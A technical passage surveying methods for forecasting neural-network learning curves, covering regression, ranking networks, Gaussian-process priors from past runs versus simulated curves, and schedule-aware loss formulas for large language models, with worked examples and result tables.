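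In each test, the forecasting models were trained on 100 randomly chosen finished runs and tested on the rest. The table shows $R^2$ for forecasts made from the first quarter of each curve. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in final performance that the forecasts explain, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Networks | Curve only | Architecture only | Hyperparameters only | All three |
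|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| Deep residual networks, TinyImageNet | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Recurrent language models, Penn Treebank | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| One convolutional design with varied settings, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.96 |

Most of the forecast's accuracy comes from the partial curve. The architecture alone gave a good forecast only for the residual networks, which had between 14 and 110 layers.

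Baker and colleagues compared their method, support vector regression, with the two Bayesian methods of the time, Domhan's weighted sum and the Bayesian neural network from Klein's group. On every data set, at least one of two versions of the regression was more accurate than both. Most of these runs cut the learning rate in sudden steps, which makes accuracy jump in ways the Bayesian methods' formulas can't fit. The group therefore repeated the test on 630 small convolutional networks with a smoothly decaying learning rate. With a quarter of the curve visible, regression had an $R^2$ of 0.95 and the Bayesian neural network 0.31. Domhan's method had 0.48, but only after the group removed its most extreme forecasts.

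These results don't show that Bayesian methods are worse in general. Domhan's method had no access to the 100 finished runs, so part of the gap comes from that extra data. The comparison with the Bayesian network is fairer, because it had those runs and partial curves from other runs. But it doesn't take the current run's partial curve as an input, and the table shows that this curve is by far the most useful information.

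Regression was also much faster. Training a regression model took 0.006 seconds and each forecast took 0.00006 seconds, compared with about a minute per forecast for Domhan's method.

### From a forecast to a stopping rule

Regression gives a single number, and a stopping rule needs to know how far off it may be. Baker and colleagues estimated this with leave-one-out cross-validation: leave out one finished run, train on the others, forecast the missing run, and repeat for every run. (Their introduction mentions small ensembles of models instead, but this is the procedure they describe.) The typical error, $\sigma_T$, depends on the number of epochs $T$ seen so far. Assuming normally distributed errors, the rule stops a run when

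$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{y_{\text{best}}-\hat{y}_m}{\sigma_T}\right) \ge \Delta,$$

where the left side is the probability that the run will fail to beat the best one so far. Setting $\Delta$ to 0.99 is the same as a stopping threshold of 1%.

The forecast in the first example was 0.69. If the best run so far reached 0.72 and the typical error is 0.02, the chance of failure is 93%, and the run continues even with $\Delta$ at 0.95. If the error later shrinks to 0.01 and the forecast stays the same, the chance of failure rises to 99.9% and the run stops. A weakness of the rule is that $\sigma_T$ is the same for every configuration, so it assumes that forecasts are as accurate for a run unlike any of the earlier ones as for a typical run.

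In a replay of recorded residual-network runs on CIFAR-10, only the cautious setting of 0.99 consistently kept the best network, and it still made the search 3.4 times faster. The group then ran a complete architecture search with MetaQNN, which uses the results of past networks to decide which to try next. For each stopped run, MetaQNN received the forecast in place of a real result. The search was 3.8 times faster, and after longer training its best networks reached just under 93% accuracy, about the same as in the original search. Adding the rule to Hyperband roughly halved the computing time needed to try the same number of configurations.

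The 100 finished runs limit these savings. Suppose a search trains 100 networks fully and stops all others after a tenth of their training. With 1,000 networks in total, it is 5.3 times faster than a search that never stops a run early. With 200 it is only 1.8 times faster, and with 100 it saves no time. Prediction models from an earlier search make these full runs unnecessary if they also fit the new search. In the Hyperband simulations, reusing them raised the speedup to as much as sevenfold.

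### Predicting which of two runs will win

To stop a run, it is enough to know that it will lose to the current best. Wistuba and Pedapati trained a neural network, LCRankNet, to answer this directly. The network gives each run a score $f$, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that run $i$ will beat run $j$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{f_i - f_j}}{1+e^{f_i-f_j}}.$$

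Two runs with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of winning, and a run whose score is 1 higher than the other's has a 73% chance. Training uses pairs of runs whose winner is already known and adjusts the network so that its scores give those winners a higher probability.

Predicting which run will do better makes it easier to learn from other data sets. An accuracy of 60% may be excellent on one data set and poor on another, but the signs that one run will overtake another may be similar on both. LCRankNet's inputs are the partial curve, the architecture, any other hyperparameters, and a label for the data set. The network represents each label as a list of numbers, which start out random for a new data set and improve as curves from that data set arrive. *Inductive Transfer for Neural Architecture Optimization* (2019) had already used curves from other data sets to extrapolate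 new ones. It reduced each partial curve to its highest accuracy so far, to limit the number of parameters.

Wistuba and Pedapati trained 200 convolutional architectures on each of five image data sets. To test LCRankNet on one data set, they gave it the 800 curves from the other four. In the first test, several methods ranked 50 runs using at most the first 30% of each curve and five finished runs from the same data set. LCRankNet's rankings were the most accurate on all five data sets, especially when little or none of the curve was available. The matching method from Chandrashekaran and Lane came second. Baker's regression had the smallest squared error, but its rankings varied a lot between repetitions because small changes in the forecasts reorder runs that are nearly tied. Baker's regression was also designed for 100 finished runs rather than five, and the 800 extra curves gave LCRankNet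 a large advantage.

The second test was a random search over 200 architectures for each data set. The forecasting methods made a stopping decision every three epochs. The table shows the total computing time for all five searches. Regret here is the accuracy lost compared with training every network to the end.

| Method | Total GPU-hours | Average regret, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Never stopping | 5,792 | 0 |
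| Domhan's weighted sum | 1,934 | 0.42 |
| Baker's regression | 643 | 0 |
| Hyperband | 605 | 0.37 |
| Chandrashekaran and Lane's matching | 352 | 0.25 |
| Successive halving | 334 | 0.30 |
| LCRankNet | 152 | 0.08 |

All three trend-based methods were much faster than Domhan's and found better networks. Wistuba and Pedapati had to make Domhan's method wait 30 epochs before stopping a run, because its forecasts from short curves were too low. Matching, however, did only slightly better than successive halving, which makes no forecasts. Baker's regression was slower but found the best network every time. It used only as much computing time per data set as 15 to 32 average full runs, so it can evidently work with far fewer than 100 finished runs.

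LCRankNet was 38 times faster than never stopping runs early, and 93 times faster on CIFAR-100, its best case. These figures leave out the time needed to produce the curves from the other data sets. If those networks took as long to train as the ones in the search, the 800 curves took more than 4,000 GPU-hours. LCRankNet would make up that time after four or five searches compared with never stopping, but only after well over a hundred compared with successive halving. The curves are therefore rarely worth collecting for this purpose alone, though they are very useful to someone who already has them.

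LCRankNet stopped any run that it judged less than 45% likely to beat the best run so far. Domhan's group had used a threshold of 5%. A threshold as high as 45% inevitably stops some runs that would have won. One of these alternated in the lead with the previous best and would have finished 0.2 percentage points ahead. Another trailed for almost the whole run and overtook only at the end. Such mistakes are hard to avoid, but they do little harm when the two runs finish so close together.

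Further tests suggest that the curves from other data sets mattered more than training the network to predict winners. Without those curves, the rankings became much less reliable. When Wistuba and Pedapati trained the same network to predict accuracy instead, its rankings were better for short curves and worse for longer ones.

### Extending the curve step by step

Another approach is to predict only the next epoch, treat the prediction as a measurement, and repeat until the target epoch. Gargiani, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Rollouts for Learning Curve Extrapolation Across Hyperparameter Settings*, did this with random forests and with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Each step draws a random value from the predicted range, so running the whole process many times gives many possible continuations. Their average is the forecast,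 and their spread shows how uncertain it is. A new measurement changes the starting point of these continuations without retraining.

Gargiani and colleagues trained 5,000 configurations of a fully connected network for 50 epochs on each of four data sets, and used three quarters of the resulting learning curves to train the forecasting models. On MNIST, their recurrent network forecast more accurately than the Bayesian network from Klein's group. The random forests needed more of the curve to forecast well.

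Ding and colleagues also used the network's architecture to predict its learning curve. Their model, LC-GODE, compresses the first ten epochs into a short list of numbers representing the state of training. A second network takes the architecture as a graph, with layers or neurons as points and the connections between them as lines. A differential equation describes how the state changes over time, and the graph affects the direction and speed of that change. Solving the equation gives a prediction for any later epoch.

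The table shows the RMSE of accuracy forecasts from epoch 11 to epoch 200. "Car" and "segment" are tabular tasks with fully connected networks.

| Method | Car | Segment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-PFN, trained on simulated curves | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.133 | 0.155 |
| Gargiani's recurrent network | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.099 | 0.122 |
| LC-GODE without the architecture | 0.053 | 0.061 | 0.073 | 0.080 |
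| LC-GODE | 0.037 | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.063 |

Adding the architecture cut the error by 20% to 31%. Gargiani's network had access to real curves from the same task but still did much worse than LC-PFN on both tabular tasks, so such access does not guarantee a better forecast.

LC-GODE was also good at identifying the best networks. Given ten epochs of training from each of 1,250 CIFAR-10 networks, it chose the one that finished second. Ding and colleagues report that it makes selection 20 times faster on the tabular tasks, but this is the ratio of 200 epochs to 10 and leaves out the full runs used to train LC-GODE. Each tabular task had 550 runs, 440 for training and 110 for testing. If the whole set is treated as one search, with 440 full runs and 110 ten-epoch runs, LC-GODE saves only about 19% of the epochs.

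### When there are few earlier runs

Curves from earlier runs help most at the start of a new run. *Comparing Learning Curve Extrapolation Methods in different Contexts* (Kielhöfer, 2024) tested three simple forecasts: the average of curves from the most similar data sets, an MMF curve fitted to the points observed so far, and the last observed value. The earlier curves gave the best forecasts when few points were available, while the MMF curve or the last value did better with more points. The last value was better than the MMF curve for choosing between two algorithms, no matter how few points were available. These curves plotted performance against data-set size for conventional learning algorithms, so the result may not carry over exactly to training time. Earlier curves probably lose their advantage during training for the same reason, which is that a run's own measurements become more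 informative as it proceeds while its similarity to the earlier runs stays the same.

Early stopping also makes it harder to collect new examples. Once a search starts stopping runs early, only the promising ones reach the end, and a model trained only on those would predict that most runs turn out well. Baker's group avoided this by training its first 100 random configurations to the end. Some newer methods can also learn from incomplete curves. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* tests this by cutting off 40% of its past LCBench curves at a random point between 20% and 80% of training.

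### When the new run is different

A new run can differ from the earlier ones in several ways, and some do more harm to the forecast than others.

Predictions get somewhat worse when the new architectures differ moderately from those in the training examples. Baker and colleagues trained their regression on residual networks below a certain depth and tested it on deeper ones. $R^2$ was 0.81 with a cutoff of 32 layers and 0.85 with a cutoff of 62, compared with 0.86 to 0.92 when the training examples covered all depths.

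A change in the learning-rate schedule could make predictions worse still. In one of Baker's collections, every run cut its learning rate at epoch 30. A model trained on those runs would predict a jump at epoch 30 even if a new run made the cut at epoch 40. The regression predicted well when the number of cuts varied between runs, but in that test the earlier runs included the same kinds of schedule as the new ones.

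Evidence that these predictors work on new tasks is mixed. Gargiani and colleagues trained their recurrent network only on MNIST, then applied it to other data sets without retraining. It adjusted its forecasts once it was given the first few epochs, but the researchers describe the results as preliminary. Newer systems learn from many tasks instead of one. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) trains one network to predict validation error and another to predict running time, using curves from earlier data sets. A new search starts with these trained networks and updates them as results come in.

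Quick-Tune, a system for choosing and fine-tuning a pretrained image model, predicts from the curves of earlier runs. In November 2026, Fredsgaard and colleagues compared it with their own model, ICICLE, which had trained only on simulated curves. The test covered 86 image tasks with 33 hyperparameters. Quick-Tune had learned from related tasks in the same collection, which should have given it an advantage, but ICICLE had lower average regret (0.103 compared with 0.133). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.006 to 0.056, so ICICLE's advantage could be very small. It was clear only on the group of tasks with the largest budget, 16 hours per search, and not on those with one or four hours. The result shows that curves from related tasks are not always better than a good simulation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the curves the systems learned from, because they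 also differ in their networks and in how they choose what to train next.

Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, tested the approach on language models using TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for tables of any kind. Its prior doesn't describe learning curves, so its information about training comes from the records of earlier runs in its input. On StepLaw, a collection of runs with varied model sizes and optimizer settings, TabPFN's average error in final loss was 0.006 for model sizes that the earlier runs covered. For larger models, the error was 0.023, almost four times as high and no better than that of XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. On another collection, which varied the mix of training data, removing the name of the mix from the inputs raised the error for larger models nearly eightfold. Every mix in that test had appeared in the earlier runs, so the test doesn't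 show how well TabPFN would handle a new one.

These forecasts used no measurements from the new run. For seven larger runs in a third collection, adding the first 20% of each run's curve cut the average error on the rest of the curve by 56%, though the error fell much more for some runs than for others.

On August 25, 2026, Li and Liu also recorded predictions for a public language model with 535 billion parameters that was still being trained. They gave TabPFN data from four smaller runs and five measurements from the first 4% of the large run. Over the next 14 measurements, up to about 15% of training, TabPFN's average error was 0.022. The developers' scaling law, a formula fitted to the same four smaller runs, had an error of 0.058. With only the smaller runs as input, TabPFN's error was 0.079, so its advantage over the formula came entirely from the five measurements of the large run.

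## Should a Bayesian prior come from past runs or from simulated curves?

Most trend-based methods use finished runs instead of a prior, but finished runs can also supply the prior. This avoids having to guess in advance what learning curves look like, though the forecasts depend on how closely the past runs resemble the new one. Simulated curves are easy to generate in unlimited numbers, but they have only the shapes that someone thought to include.

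### A prior made of averages

Suppose the past runs on a task averaged 0.60 accuracy at epoch 10, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.75 at epoch 50, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The correlation between the two accuracies is 0.8, so runs that were ahead early mostly finished ahead. If the accuracies are jointly normal, these five numbers fully specify a prior for the two epochs.

A new run reaches 0.70 at epoch 10. The forecast for epoch 50 then has

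$$\text{mean} = 0.75 + 0.8\cdot\frac{0.08}{0.10}\,(0.70-0.60) = 0.814, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = 0.08\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.048.$$

If the best run so far finished at 0.85, the measurement at epoch 10 raises the new run's chance of beating it from 11% to 23%.

A least-squares line fitted to the past runs to predict accuracy at epoch 50 from accuracy at epoch 10 has a slope of 0.8 × 0.08/0.10 = 0.64. It also predicts 0.814, so the Bayesian and trend-based methods give the same central forecast. The Bayesian version is more flexible, however, because one joint distribution over all epochs works for partial curves of any length, while Baker's group needed a separate regression model for each length. The Bayesian version can also use data from past runs that never finished.

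### Empirical Gaussian Processes

*Empirical Gaussian Processes*, from the same group as the latent Kronecker models, applies this idea to whole curves. Given $S$ complete past curves $f_1,\dots,f_S$, the prior's mean and covariance functions are simply

$$\mu(t) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} f_i(t), \qquad k(t,t') = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\bigl(f_i(t)-\mu(t)\bigr)\bigl(f_i(t')-\mu(t')\bigr).$$

Because the covariance is an average over past curves, the central forecast always has the form

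$$\hat{y}(t) = \mu(t) + \sum_{i=1}^{S} w_i\,\bigl(f_i(t)-\mu(t)\bigr),$$

where the weights $w_i$ depend on the partial curve. The forecast is the average past curve plus a weighted sum of the past curves' deviations from it. This is close to Chandrashekaran and Lane's matching, except that all the past curves go into one fit, instead of each being stretched and shifted separately.

With enough past curves, the estimated prior converges to the Gaussian process that best approximates the true distribution of curves. Even that approximation can be wrong in ways that affect stopping. In the earlier example of quick starters and late bloomers, a run with 64% accuracy at epoch 10 would probably finish near either 80% or 90%. A Gaussian prior with the same means and covariances gives a single peak around 85%. Its estimate of the chance of beating 85% is 50%, close to the correct 53%, but its estimate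 for beating 95% is 2.9%, about half the correct 5.7%. If the record were 95% and runs were stopped when their chance of beating it fell below 5%, the Gaussian model would stop a run that the exact calculation would continue.

Past runs also give no information about epochs they never reached. Suppose they all ended at epoch 50 and the new run will last 80 epochs. Extending the estimates from past runs to epoch 80 would shrink the uncertainty there to the measurement noise, when it should be large. To prevent this, *Empirical Gaussian Processes* starts from a standard base Gaussian process and learns only how the past curves differ from it. This correction fades at epochs far from the data, so the forecast returns to the base model and its wider uncertainty. Forecasts that far out are cautious but not informative, because the base model is a general one for smooth functions.

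### When past runs stopped early

A search that stops poor runs leaves a biased set of finished runs. Suppose that in the first example, the search had stopped every run below 0.60 at epoch 10, which is half of all runs. The other half would average 0.80 at epoch 50, compared with 0.75 for all runs. Someone who estimated the prior from the finished runs alone would think a new, untrained configuration had about a 21% chance of beating 0.85, when the true chance is 11%.

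Keeping the stopped runs can correct this. Each past run then contributes the probability of the measurements it has, and the missing ones are left out of the calculation:

$$\log L = \sum_{i=1}^{S} \log \mathcal{N}\bigl(y^{(i)}_{1:T_i} \,\big|\, \mu_{1:T_i},\; \Sigma_{1:T_i} + \sigma^2 I\bigr).$$

Here $T_i$ is the last epoch of run $i$, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the unknown mean and covariance, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm finds suitable values by repeating two steps:

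1. Use the current mean and covariance to predict the missing part of each curve, along with the uncertainty of that prediction.
2. Recalculate the mean and covariance from the filled-in curves, adding the uncertainty from the first step to the covariance.

Without this added uncertainty, the filled-in values would count as real measurements and past runs would look more predictable than they are. Both steps have exact formulas, and *Empirical Gaussian Processes* reports that a few rounds are usually enough.

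In the example, the stopped runs averaged 0.52 at epoch 10. The line through the finished runs still has the correct slope of 0.64, because the search selected runs only by their accuracy at epoch 10. Extending the line to the stopped runs gives them a predicted average of 0.70 at epoch 50. Averaging this with the finished runs' 0.80 gives 0.75, the correct value.

The correction depends on two conditions. First, the decision to stop a run must depend only on measurements that are in the data. An automatic rule that compares the logged accuracy with a threshold meets this condition. The condition fails if an engineer stops runs based on an unrecorded metric, or if someone deletes the stopped runs from the log. When the condition holds, statisticians call the data "missing at random", which can be confusing because the stopping may follow a strict rule.

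Second, the model has to describe the missing parts correctly, and the finished runs may not be enough to check this. Suppose some runs in a search improve early and others improve late, and the search stops every run below 66% at epoch 10. This stops 84% of the late-improving runs. The stopped runs would have averaged 87% at epoch 50, but a Gaussian model fitted to the remaining data predicts an average of 83%, because so few late-improving runs ran long enough to show how much they improve. Letting a small random share of runs finish regardless of early performance would provide the missing evidence, but it would take more training time.

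### The test on LCBench

*Empirical Gaussian Processes* tests the method on all 35 LCBench data sets. For each one, the researchers held back 1,000 curves for testing and estimated the prior from the rest. They cut short a random 40% of these past curves, so the shortened runs were no worse on average than the others. The test shows that the method can use incomplete curves, but not that it removes the bias that arises when a search stops its worst runs.

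The other methods were a power law fitted to each partial curve, the last observed value, and LC-PFN, the network trained on simulated curves. The table shows each method's average rank, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), by CRPS, the score that takes uncertainty into account.

| Share of curve seen | Empirical Gaussian process | LC-PFN | Last observed value | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 2.00 | 3.03 | 3.94 |
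| 40% | 1.54 | 1.63 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| 70% | 1.60 | 2.57 | 1.83 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 1.89 | 2.97 | 1.14 | 4.00 |

The past curves helped most early in a run. With 10% of the curve visible, the empirical Gaussian process also had the lowest RMSE on every data set. At 40%, it had a small lead over LC-PFN in CRPS, doing better on 21 data sets and worse on 14. By 90%, predicting the last observed value usually worked best.

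The averages don't show how much the results differed between data sets. On "airlines", with 40% of the curve visible, the empirical Gaussian process had half the RMSE of LC-PFN. On "adult", its RMSE was 2.6 times as high as LC-PFN's, and even using the last observed value as the prediction was more accurate than the Gaussian process. So a prior can fit poorly even when it is estimated from the same data set. One possible reason is that a single Gaussian distribution has to cover both runs that barely learn and runs that do very well.

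The ranking improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of past curves, so going from 100 curves to 200 helped about as much as going from 500 to 1,000. A higher share of complete curves also helped. The researchers acknowledge that the method may not estimate a prior well from few past curves, and that stronger assumptions about curve shape may then be necessary.

LCBench suits this method well because it has up to a thousand past curves for each data set. A developer starting on a new data set has no past curves for it and can only use curves from other tasks.

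### Past runs from other tasks

*Inductive Transfer for Neural Architecture Optimization* presents an early Bayesian model of this kind. It predicts final accuracy as the sum of a typical level for the data set, an adjustment for the architecture, a term for how well the architecture suits the data set, and a multiple of the best accuracy so far. The parameters have Gaussian priors, which the model updates using runs from other data sets before many runs on the new one are available.

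Random searches on five image data sets took 105 GPU-hours in total when this model was used to stop runs early. They took 232 with Chandrashekaran and Lane's matching, 261 with Baker's regression, and 1,866 when every network was trained to the end. The average loss of accuracy was about 0.02 percentage points. But this model had curves from the four other data sets and the competing methods did not, so the result mainly shows that such curves are useful.

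A fairer way to compare real and simulated curves is to train similar networks on each. *Tune My Adam, Please!* does this for the hyperparameters of Adam, a widely used optimizer. Its model, Adam-PFN, follows the design and training procedure of FT-PFN, which forecasts from the partial curves of many configurations. But Adam-PFN is trained on real curves from TaskSet instead of simulated ones. The training set covers 878 tasks, each with the same 1,000 configurations of eight hyperparameters.

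The researchers added variety by distorting the accuracy scale. They passed each curve through the cumulative distribution function of a randomly chosen beta distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. One such function squares every value, so runs that ended at 0.6 and 0.8 now end at 0.36 and 0.64, as if the task were harder. Another moves the same runs to 0.84 and 0.96, as if it were easier. The order of the runs stays the same, so good hyperparameters remain good.

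The test used 12 text classification tasks outside the training set. The table shows the median results when 1,000 measurements were available.

| Model | Training curves | Log-likelihood | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam-PFN | Real, with distorted scales | 5.42 | 0.00046 |
| Adam-PFN | Real, unchanged | 5.04 | 0.00054 |
| Adam-PFN | Real, blended with each other | 4.99 | 0.00067 |
| FT-PFN | Simulated | 3.47 | 0.00171 |

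Most of the improvement came from using real curves, which cut the squared error by 68% even without distortion. In a hyperparameter search, Adam-PFN took about 150 epochs to reach the regret that FT-PFN reached after about 750.

However, these test tasks resembled the training tasks, which included many other text classifiers with recurrent networks. The researchers also tried several less familiar tasks from the example programs of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. On these, Adam-PFN ranked best early in the search, but FT-PFN eventually overtook it. Knowing which Adam settings usually work helps at the start of almost any task, but a broader prior can be better once the search has its own measurements. Adam-PFN also works only for the eight hyperparameters in its training data.

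The blended curves in the table come from Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025). In *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning*, they had only 16 PD1 tasks to train on, far fewer than Adam-PFN, so they created more by averaging curves, first between two data sets and then between two configurations. If a configuration reached 0.70 on one data set and 0.90 on another, an equal blend reaches 0.80.

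On seven other PD1 tasks, Lee and colleagues ran the same search with two networks, one trained on the blended real curves and one only on simulated curves. After 300 epochs, average regret was 0.002 with real curves and 0.008 with simulated ones. This is good evidence for past runs because both searches used the same selection rule. When the score also included a penalty for training time, the advantage of real curves was less consistent. Under the strongest penalty, regret was 0.117 with real curves and 0.152 with simulated ones, but under a penalty a quarter as strong, it was almost equal (0.059 and 0.060).

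Blending two configurations can produce a curve that is wrong for the blended hyperparameters. If one learning rate is too low and another too high, a value in between may work better than either, but the blended curve shows only their average. This may explain why blending did slightly worse than leaving the curves unchanged in the Adam experiments. Blending improved there when the researchers stopped blending the hyperparameters.

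### A prior from a few smaller models

All these methods learned from thousands of curves. For language models, where each run can be expensive, a developer may have only a couple of dozen. In *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) compensated by giving a Gaussian process more structure. They trained small language models in a grid of five widths and six depths, and predicted the entire loss curves of some models from those of the others. "Zero-shot" means the forecast uses no measurements from the run it predicts.

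Their model has two levels. All curves vary around one shared average curve, and models of the same width form a group. Each group has a few hidden numbers that the software estimates from the data, and groups with similar numbers have similar curves. A person chooses this structure, and the past runs determine everything else.

The predicted losses were off by 0.10 to 0.12 on average over the whole curve, depending on which models the group left out. A simpler two-level Gaussian process was off by 0.18 to 0.20. The Bayesian neural network from Klein's group was off by almost 3, which made it useless here, but its original tests used at least 256 configurations. Even an error of 0.1 is too large to choose between similar models, because final losses in the grid ranged from about 2.6 to 3.4 and neighbouring models often differed by less than 0.1.

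The forecasts were more useful for estimating a scaling law, which here describes how the lowest achievable loss falls as training compute increases. Schram and colleagues fitted a power law to the real and predicted curves together and repeated this ten times to measure the uncertainty.

| Compute used, as a share of the full grid | Estimated exponent | Fall in loss for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
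| 21% | −0.043 ± 0.002 | 9% |
| 34% | −0.052 ± 0.005 | 11% |
| 85% | −0.059 ± 0.006 | 13% |
| 100% (no predictions) | −0.056 | 12% |

The estimate made with a third of the compute was close to the one from the full grid. The version that used the least compute was clearly wrong, but its margin of error was too small to indicate this. The ten repetitions used the same past runs, so their agreement shows only that the calculation was stable.

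Choosing the runs carefully also helped. Training the shallowest model of each width first, and then repeatedly training whichever model had the most uncertain forecast, gave more consistent scaling laws than choosing at random and used less compute than training the largest models first. But the forecasting model can't predict results for a width that is missing from the past runs, so it can't extrapolate to arbitrarily large models.

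### ICICLE: a broader simulation

The results so far favour real curves, at least for tasks similar to the past ones. Fredsgaard and colleagues obtained a different result by improving the simulation. Their prior for ICICLE keeps the core of FT-PFN's, in which a random neural network turns hyperparameters into curves, and makes it more realistic in several ways:

- Hyperparameters can be continuous numbers, ordered levels or unordered categories, such as the choice of optimizer. FT-PFN's are all continuous.
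- A simulated task can have up to 32 hyperparameters instead of 10.
- Measurement noise occasionally produces large outliers.
- Values fall on a grid, as real accuracies do. With 1,000 validation examples, for example, accuracy can change only in steps of 0.001.
- Some configurations diverge. Their performance collapses, either permanently or for part of the run.

The random networks also have fewer layers, which strengthens the effect of the hyperparameters on the curves.

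ICICLE has 1.28 million parameters, about 9% of FT-PFN's 14.7 million, but was trained on five times as many simulated tasks. It takes each hyperparameter as a separate input, so the same network can handle search spaces of different sizes. On LCBench, PD1 and TaskSet, its regret was similar to FT-PFN's throughout the search.

The result against Quick-Tune was more surprising. For *Quick-Tune*, Pineda Arango, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 24 pretrained image models with more than 20,000 configurations in total, which took 32 GPU-months. Quick-Tune uses these runs to train a Gaussian process with a neural network inside it, similar to DyHPO's, and a second network that predicts training time. Both receive features that describe the data set and keep learning during the search. The search did worse without the training on other data sets, so the past runs do help Quick-Tune.

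Even so, ICICLE had lower average regret on the 86 image tasks described earlier (0.103 compared with 0.133). Most of the evidence comes from the 26 tasks with the largest budget, since the other 60 showed no clear difference.

The two systems also choose runs differently. Quick-Tune forecasts only the next epoch and divides the expected improvement by the predicted training time. ICICLE uses ifBO's rule, which forecasts a random number of epochs ahead, and adjusts it for training time. As Fredsgaard and colleagues describe it, this adjustment uses the times recorded in the benchmark, whereas Quick-Tune has to predict them. In a real search, ICICLE would also have to estimate them.

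The group also trained a smaller version of FT-PFN's network on ICICLE's prior, and it did about as well as ICICLE on the image tasks. The new way of processing hyperparameters therefore probably isn't why ICICLE beat Quick-Tune. The simulated prior, the selection rule, or both could explain the advantage, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

### Why these results are compatible

The comparisons seem to disagree about which source of curves is better, but they asked different questions.

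| Comparison | Source of the past curves | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, against LC-PFN | Same data set as the new run | Forecast error | Past curves better, mainly early in the run |
| *Tune My Adam, Please!*, against FT-PFN | Other tasks with the same eight hyperparameters | Forecast error and regret | Past curves better on similar tasks; simulated curves better later on unfamiliar ones |
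| Lee and colleagues, real against simulated curves | Other PD1 tasks | Regret | Past curves better |
| Fredsgaard and colleagues, against Quick-Tune | Other image data sets | Regret | Simulated curves slightly better overall |

The past runs were most similar to the new ones on LCBench, where they came from the same data set. The Adam and PD1 experiments changed the task but kept the same few hyperparameters. Quick-Tune's problem was the hardest, with 33 hyperparameters and 24 pretrained models. Its 20,000 runs, around 230 per data set, are few for such a large space, so a new configuration may have no close match among them.

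The measures also differ, and lower forecast error doesn't guarantee lower regret. Rakotoarison and colleagues found that the same FT-PFN forecasts led to very different results under different selection rules. ICICLE's lower regret therefore doesn't show that its forecasts were more accurate than Quick-Tune's. The experiment by Lee and colleagues is the clearest test of the curves themselves because only the network changed, but it covers just seven test tasks.

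The two sources can also be combined. *Tune My Adam, Please!* suggests training a network on a mixture of real and simulated curves, or on simulated curves first and then fine-tuning it on real ones. A search could also start with Adam-PFN and switch to FT-PFN later, which would fit how the two performed on the unfamiliar tasks. The researchers left all three ideas for future work.

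## Predicting the final loss of large language models

Large language models change the forecasting problem in two ways. A full training run can take weeks or months, so a developer can complete only a few at the planned size and doesn't have a collection of finished runs to learn from. The loss also often falls sharply near the end of training, when the learning rate comes down, instead of flattening out smoothly.

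The developer does have some advantages. Smaller models of the same design take much less compute to train. A model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data needs only about a hundredth as much. The developer also chooses the learning-rate schedule, the plan for how the learning rate changes during training, and can therefore account for the late drop in a forecast. Training loss also normally tracks validation loss closely, because each piece of text is usually used only once in training.

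Forecasts for language models are trend-based, since they mostly rely on shorter or smaller runs and don't use an explicit prior over curves. Baker's group presented its regression models without explaining when a trend would carry over to a new run. For language models, the statistics of noisy training steps partly explain this, which helps identify runs where a forecast will fail.

### Why the loss drops late in training

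Most schedules begin with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises from zero to its peak. The popular cosine schedule then lowers it along half a cosine wave for the rest of the run. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule keeps the learning rate at its peak until near the end of the run and then lowers it, often over the last 10% to 20%.

With a high learning rate, training progresses quickly, but the steps overshoot in some directions. In *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024) compare this to going down a slide while swinging from one side wall to the other. Lowering the learning rate shrinks the swings, which reduces the loss further than moving down the slide does alone.

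A power law fitted to the stable phase can't anticipate this drop. The drop also limits the data available for ordinary scaling laws, which developers fit to the final losses of completed runs. Halfway through a 100,000-step cosine run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss at that point poorly predicts the final loss of a run planned for 50,000 steps. Each completed run therefore provides only one data point for an ordinary scaling law.

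### Formulas that include the schedule

Tissue and colleagues add the schedule to the power law. Their formula for the loss after $s$ steps is

$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2, \qquad S_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{s}\eta_j, \qquad S_2 = \sum_{j=1}^{s}\frac{1-\lambda^{s-j+1}}{1-\lambda}\,(\eta_{j-1}-\eta_j),$$

where $\eta_j$ is the learning rate at step $j$. $S_1$ is the sum of all learning rates so far. It replaces the number of steps because steps with a lower learning rate move the model's parameters less.

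$S_2$ measures how far the learning rate has fallen. The group noticed that the loss keeps moving in its old direction for a while after the learning rate changes, so the formula spreads the effect of each cut over the following steps. They used $\lambda = 0.999$, which puts about 63% of the effect within the first 1,000 steps.

They fitted the formula to two 20,000-step runs of a model with 594 million parameters. One run had a constant learning rate of 0.0002 and the other followed a cosine schedule down to zero. The result was

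$$L(s) = 2.628 + 0.429\,S_1^{-0.550} - 0.411\,S_2.$$

Suppose a new run of the same model keeps the learning rate at 0.0002 for 54,000 steps, then lowers it linearly to zero over the last 6,000.

| Point in the run | Power-law part | Effect of lowering the rate | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 54,000 | 2.744 | 0 | 2.744 |
| Step 60,000, if the rate had stayed constant | 2.737 | 0 | 2.737 |
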